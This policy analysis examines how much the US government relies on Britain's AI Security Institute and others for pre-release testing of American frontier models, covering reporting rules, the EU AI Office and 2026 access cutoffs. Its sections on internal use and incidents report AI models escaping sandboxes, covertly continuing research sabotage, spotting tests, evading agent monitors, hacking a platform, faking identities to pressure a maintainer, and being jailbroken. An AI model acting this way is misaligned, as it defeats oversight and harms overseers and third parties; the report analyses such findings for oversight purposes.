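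Canada has access to OpenAI's latest high-performance models through the company's cyber programme for governments. Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI to expand Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to Korea* names Canada and the United States as existing users of the programme, which Japan and South Korea were joining. In July 2026 the Canadian and Korean institutes signed a memorandum with each other (Khan 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*), so some findings may pass between allies without going through Washington or London.

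Singapore, Australia and France have contributed mainly to the Network's testing methods. Singapore ran the language tests and coordinated their analysis. Australia repeated some of them in Mandarin and helped run the third exercise's hacking tests. France supplied an internal hacking test and tried different instructions for the AI graders. This work does not require early access to an American model, and it is not evidence that these countries have any.

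### What the United States learns about its own developers

The public record shows no clear case of the US government learning about an unreleased American model from an ally other than Britain. The known arrangements mostly give allies access too late or too briefly for that. ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after the first partners, and the Korean agency got its access about a week before an American order took it away.

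The EU could become an exception because its AI Office, unlike AISI and CAISI, has a legal right to be told of the largest training runs. Private exchanges may also have produced more than the public record shows, since ENISA had access to OpenAI's latest models and cyber agencies talk to each other constantly. American officials could still get useful findings from the smaller institutes once a model is public, especially about how it behaves in languages that few American testers speak. But if they lost AISI's findings on a model still weeks from release, they would have little reason to expect that Singapore, Tokyo or Ottawa could replace them.

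## What testers learn about training runs and research use inside the companies

American officials can learn from an ally's tests what a model can do, but they learn far less about how the company trained it or what its staff have been using it for. For a little over a year, the US government had a legal means of asking developers about their training runs.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to supply information that bears on national defence. Developers had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a cluster of chips in one data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had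 to report the cluster's location and computing power.

These thresholds applied only to very large projects. A cluster of 100,000 chips with a combined capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, running at 40 per cent efficiency, needs about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

For each qualifying model, the developer had to describe:

- the training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from attack
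- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of its own adversarial safety tests

The word "planning" mattered most, because it meant officials could hear of a model before it existed. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to report every quarter on any qualifying training run under way or planned for the next six months, and then to answer detailed questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

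The department never finished the rule. The White House had announced in January 2024 that it was already using the act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems, so the department did collect something. But the act keeps such information confidential, and outsiders do not know how many companies reported or what they disclosed. Companies may have had little to report, since the research group Epoch AI estimated that the first publicly known model to pass 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

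Trump revoked the order, and with it the reporting requirement, on 20 January 2025, just as companies were starting to train models large enough to trigger the requirement. The government could keep the reports it already had, but they covered plans for 2025 and are of little use for understanding 2026 models.

British testing replaces only a small part of this.

| What developers had to report | What AISI's access can supply |
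|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | Only what the developer volunteers |
| Location and power of large clusters | Almost nothing |
| Security of the weights | Little, since AISI tests models and not data centres |
| Results of the developer's safety tests | Independent results, often more useful than the developer's own |

The US government may well be better off with AISI's findings on safety tests than it was with the company reports required by the 2023 order. A company's account of its own tests is easier to doubt, and the order did not give the government a copy of the model to check that account against. Britain has no obvious advantage in learning the size and timing of training runs, because most of the clusters are in the United States, where American officials can ask the companies, the chip suppliers or the local electricity utility.

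### Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement

A government that knew about every training run would still not know when a company had started using the resulting model. Anthropic's record on this is unusually good for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network. According to the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its tests, an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to a limited group of customers.

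| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version |
| Unpublished, before 7 April | AISI gets a pre-release version |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model |

Anthropic therefore had 42 days of internal use before the announcement. If AISI or CAISI first got access *a* days before the announcement, the company's head start over government testers was:

head start = 42 − *a* days

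Neither AISI nor Anthropic has published how long before the announcement of Mythos Preview government testers got access to it. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access to assess a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release (METR 2026). If government testers got Mythos Preview two weeks before its announcement, Anthropic had already used it for 28 days. If they got it one week before, Anthropic had used it for 35 days. Anthropic would have had no head start only if a government had received the early version on the same day as the company's staff, and there is no public sign that one did.

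A model that can work on its successor can do a lot in a month. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model, staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, for generating data and as an autonomous agent, including for model training and security. The model often worked without frequent human involvement. It did not have permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried Anthropic.

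The early version also behaved worse than the one customers got. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, review the incidents in the system card. One early version broke out of a restricted environment and posted about its success on public websites. A model asked to stop one evaluation job shut down others as well. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic judged the final one greatly improved.

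For the first time, Anthropic had reviewed a model's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A government tester with two weeks and a later version could easily have missed it too, which is a problem for anyone who relies on pre-deployment testing. Officials in London and Washington could read about the incidents because Anthropic chose to describe them. The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though it judged that they posed no significant safety risk with this model.

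Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but its August 2026 risk report also covers an unreleased internal model, called "Model 2". Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. On a general index of capabilities, it was only about a month's progress ahead. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for specialised internal work and did not bother with general skills. A model like that could influence every later model without being due for a pre-release test.

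The British government's description of AISI's work leaves open whether AISI tests models before companies use them internally. In a written question, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether ministers had discussed with their American counterparts Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 3 December that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". If "deployment" means release, the company could use a paused model internally for months before AISI tested it. If it includes internal deployment, AISI would have to test models before the company's own staff used them widely, which is a much stronger claim than the published record supports.

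### AISI's test of research sabotage

AISI can't watch Anthropic's models at work inside the company, but it has simulated that setting. In a 2026 project with Anthropic, it gave models the role of research agents at a frontier AI developer and checked whether they would undermine AI safety research. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios, which varied in the purpose and method of the research. In some, the research threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. Another AI model checked the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed its findings.

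The four models first had to carry out whole tasks without human help, and none sabotaged anything. The two newest, Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, also almost never refused to help with safety research. Refusals had been frequent in AISI's previous rounds of tests, including those in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which used a similar simulated laboratory.

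AISI then made the test harder. It had a separate model generate realistic records of an agent that had begun to sabotage its task, and gave the tested model one of these records as its own history. The tested model could repair the damage or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Sabotage without prompting | Carried on with sabotage | Hid its intentions when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% |
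| Opus 4.7, pre-release | None found | 0% | Not applicable |
| Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5–8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 5–8% |

The last column, the more disturbing one, shows how often a model's private reasoning discussed sabotage while the work it presented looked harmless. If Mythos Preview's 65 per cent held across all the cases where it carried on, it covertly sabotaged research in about 4.6 per cent of these trials (0.07 × 0.65). The same calculation gives roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent for the two older models. AISI did not know what caused the difference.

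These percentages don't estimate how often models sabotage research at Anthropic, because a real agent would rarely start work with a half-finished act of sabotage in its history, although it could when one model takes over a task from another. The unprompted test is closer to real use, but it can't rule out a low rate of sabotage. If the 297 scenarios were independent trials with one attempt each, finding no sabotage would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent, or as many as 10,000 cases at a company that gives its models a million research tasks.

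The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. When asked, all four could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use. Kirk, Souly and colleagues report in the full paper of the same name that Opus 4.7 was notably more likely than the others to raise the possibility unprompted. Its perfect score may therefore show that it behaves well in general, or only that it behaves well when it suspects a test. The models were much worse at recognising that they had not written the history AISI gave them, which makes the results of the harder test somewhat easier to trust.

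For the US government, this is probably the most useful British evidence on internal use, since CAISI has published nothing comparable. An official who read it would learn that a model already in heavy use at Anthropic could sometimes continue a sabotage attempt and hide it, but not how many copies were doing safety research or how much of their work anyone checked.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

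METR, an American non-profit evaluator, got the closest outside look at research use. Earlier in 2026 it tried the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people knowing.

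METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. It also learned when each model had become available to most employees, which outsiders usually don't know. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models this time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about 15 interviews.

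Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Calculation | Rate of progress compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
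| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and that other causes, such as hiring, accounted for the rest. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research overall may speed up by less, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run.

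Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. But METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. The benchmarks cover tasks with gradable answers, and success on them may not carry over to choosing which experiment to run.

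Readers cannot settle the argument from the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Partway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

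Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who had read only the redacted public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

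If progress really has doubled in speed, six weeks of internal use before an announcement, as with Mythos Preview, now covers about 12 weeks of progress at the old rate. AISI could therefore test every model on the day of its release and still fall further behind the company's internal models.

### The Commons committee's request

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. The company refused on 4 December. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the information was too sensitive to give the committee. She broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made the work hard for others to verify.

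Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a private copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument, at least on the reason Anthropic gave. A rival developer could exploit the redacted details, but giving them to a committee in confidence would not publish them to rivals. The risk of a leak is real, though, and grows with the number of people who have a copy. The committee also has little power to insist. It can formally demand papers, but the sanctions for refusing are largely untested in modern times, and most of the people who hold these papers are in California.

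Governments may have the information despite the refusal. White mentioned Anthropic's partnership with AISI but did not say whether AISI had seen the full report, and the US government could have asked for it privately. American officials do not need a British intermediary to find out what METR saw, since both METR and Anthropic are in the United States.

### The EU AI Office

One allied body, the European Commission's AI Office, does not have to rely on a company's goodwill, because it enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the old American threshold. The cluster of 100,000 chips that needs 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations would pass the European threshold in about three days.

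A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so the notice should arrive during training or earlier. Developers must also keep technical documentation on the computing power, time and energy that training used, and on the type and origin of the data, and hand it over on request. AISI cannot work out these facts by questioning a model.

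The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If they are not enough, it can conduct its own evaluation of the model, through the ordinary interface or with deeper access that may include source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

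These powers are weakest over internal use. The act applies to models that a company places on the EU market and exempts research and development before that point, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own work. The AI Office could therefore know the size of the training run that produced a commercial model but have no right to ask about a model like Model 2.

The act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, which limits what it could tell Washington. The Commission may exchange such information with other countries' regulatory authorities where necessary, but only if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The EU and the United States do not appear to have announced one for information about AI models. It is also doubtful whether CAISI counts as a regulatory authority, since it does not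 regulate anyone, and the NSA fits the description even less well.

If a developer told the AI Office that it was about to start a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a European official could not simply pass that on to CAISI. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so American officials might eventually see the model's name, but they wouldn't learn from it how large the run was or what the company was doing with the model. A confidentiality arrangement would help, although it would be odd for the administration to request one, given that CAISI's mandate includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation.

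### Incident reports

Trump's new AI task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The requirement's value depends on details missing from coverage of the announcement, including its legal basis, the reporting deadline, and what counts as an incident.

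In July, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Commons science committee asked the British AI minister in September what reporting requirements applied to incidents like this and whether they were adequate. If the United States had a working reporting requirement, Washington would hear about such an incident directly from OpenAI, whereas no test of a finished model would reveal that it had happened.

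But a company can report only what it notices. METR and Redwood Research, another American non-profit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal agents. Their findings cover the system as it was up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. Incident reports also leave out ordinary use, so a company could hand most of its research to AI agents without having anything to report.

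Some incidents happen while an outside tester is running the model. During an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into approving malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny attributes the disclosure to Anthropic, but AISI may have the most complete records in such cases. An American rule addressed to developers would not require a British agency to hand them over.

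California has gone further than the federal government on internal use. Its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state may pass these to the federal government. The companies write the summaries, which may lack detail, but they give Washington a domestic source of information on internal use, which British testers can usually only ask the companies about.

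## What happened when British access was cut in 2026

Twice in 2026, decisions in Washington stopped AISI from testing some new American models. In June an export-control order covered two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. In September the White House asked developers to let American agencies test new models first. The interruptions resemble a natural experiment, because if the US government depended on British findings, losing them should have harmed it in some way.

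The dates are fairly clear, but some of the most important facts come from unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone | Anthropic |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
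| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 25–28 July | AISI is using Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a cyber test | AISI |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1, which AISI has not tested | Anthropic (the release), AISI's director (the lack of access) |
| Early September | AISI has tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | The Cabinet Office |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request | Unnamed sources in both countries |
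| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision | Newspaper report only |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra before its release | AISI |

### The June export controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cyber defence. The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

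When someone uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers, but American export rules cover more than shipments. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the rules treat that as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". If a British company that has the technology shows it to the same engineer, that is a "deemed reexport". The Commerce Department applied both ideas to Anthropic. In its letter lifting the controls, the department told the company that it no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport" (quoted in Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

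It is debatable whether this reasoning covers a customer who types a question and gets an answer. Export specialists told Reuters that the order's legal basis was shaky for this reason, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The department could argue that a model's explanation of how to break into a system is itself controlled technology. No court ruled on the question before the controls ended. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

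At first it looked as if a British finding might have prompted the order. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, posted that within a few hours his colleagues had got Fable 5 to answer malicious questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock most of what the safeguards block. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) linked his post to the order but said the connection was unclear.

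The better evidence suggests that Amazon prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive phoned the treasury secretary about the findings. American officials may also have read Davies's post, but the order is not a clear case of a British test changing an American decision.

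### Whether AISI lost access in June

AISI had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, alongside the US government and private testers. Neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly what happened to AISI's access on 12 June. It almost certainly stopped, because the order covered any foreign national and Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments. AISI's San Francisco office would have helped little, because the order also applied inside the United States.

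Anthropic could still give selected testers access during the general shutdown, since CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and did at least some of that work while customers were locked out. But Anthropic would have needed a licence to give AISI's British staff access, and there is no public sign that it got one. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the following weekend lobbying for a British exemption. According to The Next Web, a source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one.

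AISI could legally use both models again from 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, while Mythos 5 went back first to American organisations. AISI must have had Mythos 5 by 25 July, when some of the events in its *Incident Report* (2026) began. The interruption probably lasted about 18 days for Fable 5. For Mythos 5 it could have lasted up to 43 days, if AISI had that version before the order. AISI could use Anthropic's other models throughout.

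Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious uses of the models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future ones. Baran reports that the department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to cooperate when British access came up again.

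### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and again limited Mythos to vetted partners (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). The Financial Times later reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 to test, although comparable American organisations had. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch (summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The report relied on unnamed people, but Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, later acknowledged the lack of access.

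AISI could still buy access to Fable 5.1 like any other customer and attack its safeguards. This was a poor substitute for access to Mythos 5.1, because Fable 5.1's safeguards could hide the underlying model's capabilities.

OpenAI, by contrast, gave AISI access to a new model at almost the same time. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release. This is one of the few facts about the September episode that a government confirmed on the record.

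Anthropic did not explain its decision. It may have been following a White House request that had not yet become public, or it may have been more cautious than OpenAI because of its promises to the Commerce Department. The July incident, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software maintainer during an AISI test, is a third possible explanation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the incident by pausing some external cyber evaluations. That would explain a delay to AISI's cyber tests better than it explains withholding the model altogether. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 favours the White House explanation, because the company wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to bring in more domestic and international partners.

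### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request itself is hard to doubt because officials from both governments confirmed it, but its timing and wording are much less certain.

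The senior official gave two reasons: the White House wanted American systems to be secure before developers shared the models with partners, and the developers were "American companies". The security argument makes sense if a new model can find flaws in software that the US government uses, because officials would want to fix those flaws before more people had the model. But that would also be a reason to withhold the model from private American testers, and the Financial Times reported that American organisations comparable to AISI did get Mythos 5.1, so the developers' nationality seems to have mattered too.

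AISI's security may also have been a concern, though the official is not reported to have raised it. In July, its systems let AI agents reach the open internet with the developers' cyber filters switched off, and AISI admitted that its monitoring was not designed to catch what the agents did there. It published an account of its security improvements on 1 October, while the request was still in force.

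The official also described US-first testing as "our policy with every new frontier model". This seems to conflict with the handling of GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before release only a few weeks earlier. Both can be true if American testers had already finished testing Astra when OpenAI gave it to AISI. The policy would then require only that American testers go first, and AISI could still test a model before its public release. But the dates when American testers had Astra are not public, and the official may have been describing a recent or unevenly applied practice as settled.

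The policy must have been fairly new. In June the same White House office and the science adviser's office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. By mid-July two unnamed people had told CNBC that the administration decided who could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programmes, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

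It is also unclear how many models the September request affected. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to AISI. Neither company confirmed that AISI had not received these models.

### The October reversal and AISI's later tests

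On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. Reuters' account of the story, carried by the Straits Times, had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's, but the interruption in AISI's access to Anthropic's newest models may have lasted more than twice as long, because Mythos 5.1 had come out 40 days before the reversal became public.

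During those weeks, AISI kept working on models it already had. On 28 September it published its study of GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, and on 23 October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real open-source project in July.

The clearest evidence that access returned is AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which it finished before OpenAI released the model. There is less evidence for the other developers. Butcher relays the Telegraph's claim that the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no AISI test of a new, unreleased model from Anthropic or Google DeepMind seems to have become public since. AISI's list of publications, which runs to 26 October, has no test of Mythos 5.1 either. AISI may have tested such models privately, or the developers may not have offered them, since the White House's reversal allowed companies to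 share models with AISI but did not require them to.

### What Washington lost

In June the US government probably lost a useful check on Anthropic's repairs. The company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic names no other government tester of the new filter. If AISI had no access, Lutnick lifted the controls without hearing whether its team, which had made quick progress against the old safeguards, could also beat the new ones. AISI could still have told CAISI about the attack it had already developed, because the order restricted access to the models but not what British officials could tell American ones.

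The July incident better shows what the US government could lose in a longer interruption. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. A comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists CAISI among the bodies that AISI promptly contacted. The comment appears to summarise AISI's technical report, and if it is accurate, the US government learned about an American model's unauthorised actions directly from British testers. There is very little other public evidence of this kind of transfer, and a blog comment is weak evidence.

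AISI could run that test only because it had access to Mythos 5, which was then otherwise mostly limited to American organisations. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5 as it later withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI would have had no incident to report. American testers might have found the behaviour themselves, but perhaps later.

Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that the simulations did not predict real-world behaviour. AISI was well placed to check the improvement because it had the original challenge and the records of what Mythos 5 had done. Without access to Mythos 5.1, it could not tell American officials whether Anthropic's model had really improved, though it could tell them that OpenAI's newest model attacked supply chains more often in simulations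 than its predecessors.

The US government still had other sources. METR had assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, and American agencies may have tested it too. On 30 June, Anthropic had also promised the government more early access, computing power for its tests, and technical staff to work alongside its testers. American officials may therefore have known more about Anthropic's models in September than in May, even without AISI.

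The episode is a poor test of how much the US government relies on British testing, because American access was growing while British testing fell, and AISI was repairing its own security over the same period. The best measure would be what American officials knew about each model before its release, but that is secret. The missing British tests caused no known harm, but the interruptions were short and involved only a few models, so even a serious dependence might not have been visible.

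The White House cut AISI off, which is some evidence that the officials responsible did not think they urgently needed its results. But those officials, who worked for the commerce secretary and the national cyber director, may not have known how much CAISI used British findings, because AISI's usual contacts are CAISI's technical staff. Washington may have reversed the cutoff because it missed having the British results, but the only cause given in public accounts is the British AI minister's lobbying.

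There is much stronger evidence that AISI can test American models only as long as the US government allows it. The government ended British access with a legal order in June, and in September it apparently needed only to ask. AISI still depends on US permission even after the reversal.

### Whether the United States can test first and still learn from Britain

Washington could require that American agencies test first and lose little by it, provided AISI gets the model early enough before release. AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days. It partially jailbroke Fable 5 in a few hours and spent two more days extending the jailbreak. If a developer sets aside 14 days for government testing and American agencies use the first ten, AISI still has four days for similar work. AISI's laboratory experiments take months, so they would not fit even if AISI had all 14 days.

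Going second can even make a British test more useful. If the Americans find a weakness and the developer repairs it, AISI can test the repaired version, which is closer to what the public will get. If the Americans share their results, AISI can also focus on subjects they covered poorly. If they don't, AISI's test is a more independent check, because American conclusions can't influence it.

The arrangement fails if the American review has no deadline. If the agencies take 13 of the 14 days, or the developer releases the model as soon as they finish, AISI's results would arrive too late to inform the decision. The June executive order gives American agencies a 30-day window but does not reserve any time afterwards for a foreign tester.

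A delay in British testing matters less when a model's release is restricted. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to selected partners and planned to add more, so a British test some weeks after 1 September could still have helped American officials decide whether to approve the expansion. When a model goes straight to the public, as Opus 5.5 did, officials have no later expansion to decide on. The reports of the October reversal do not mention whether American agencies still test first or, if they do, how many days they must leave for AISI.

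## The risks of depending on foreign evaluators

AISI is part of another country's government, so American officials would have reason to be careful about how much weight they give its results even if it had full access to American models. Events support some of the risks better than others.

### British priorities

AISI works for British ministers, who can change what it tests. In 2025 they renamed it and narrowed its public focus to security. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes this as part of a wider British turn towards the Trump administration's priorities. The change brought AISI closer to what Washington wanted, but a later British government could move it away just as quickly.

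A crisis could also divert AISI from testing American models. In late November 2026 a cyber-attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) says the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. If ministers reassigned AISI's hacking specialists to defend British departments, the US government would lose their test results while American networks were probably under attack too.

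Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who support AISI, propose that it help build a British industry of private AI testers and do more research on verification, and they note that doing less pre-release testing would free up staff. That might be sensible for Britain, but the US government would have no say in the decision.

A foreign body also cannot test some subjects well. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. By the same reasoning, AISI cannot check a model against American secrets that Washington has not shared with it.

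None of this makes AISI's results less accurate. Much of its value to the US government comes from its different priorities, since a tester that copied CAISI's list of subjects would not have spent years on loss of control. The risk is that officials treat AISI's list as complete and don't look for subjects it leaves out.

### Findings that AISI may not pass on

AISI's contracts with developers may prevent it from telling the US government what it finds. Warnings could then reach American officials late, and officials may take AISI's silence as a sign that it found nothing wrong.

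Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability unknown to Washington, and that AISI would find it 80 per cent of the time. Let *s* be the share of such findings that AISI is free to pass on. If AISI never raises false alarms and Washington hears nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

P(dangerous | silence) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.8*s*) / [0.1 × (1 − 0.8*s*) + 0.9]

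If AISI can pass on everything it finds, its silence lowers the estimated risk from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If it can pass on half, the estimate falls only to about 6 per cent, and if it can pass on nothing, the estimate stays at 10 per cent. An official who has not seen the contracts cannot tell which case applies.

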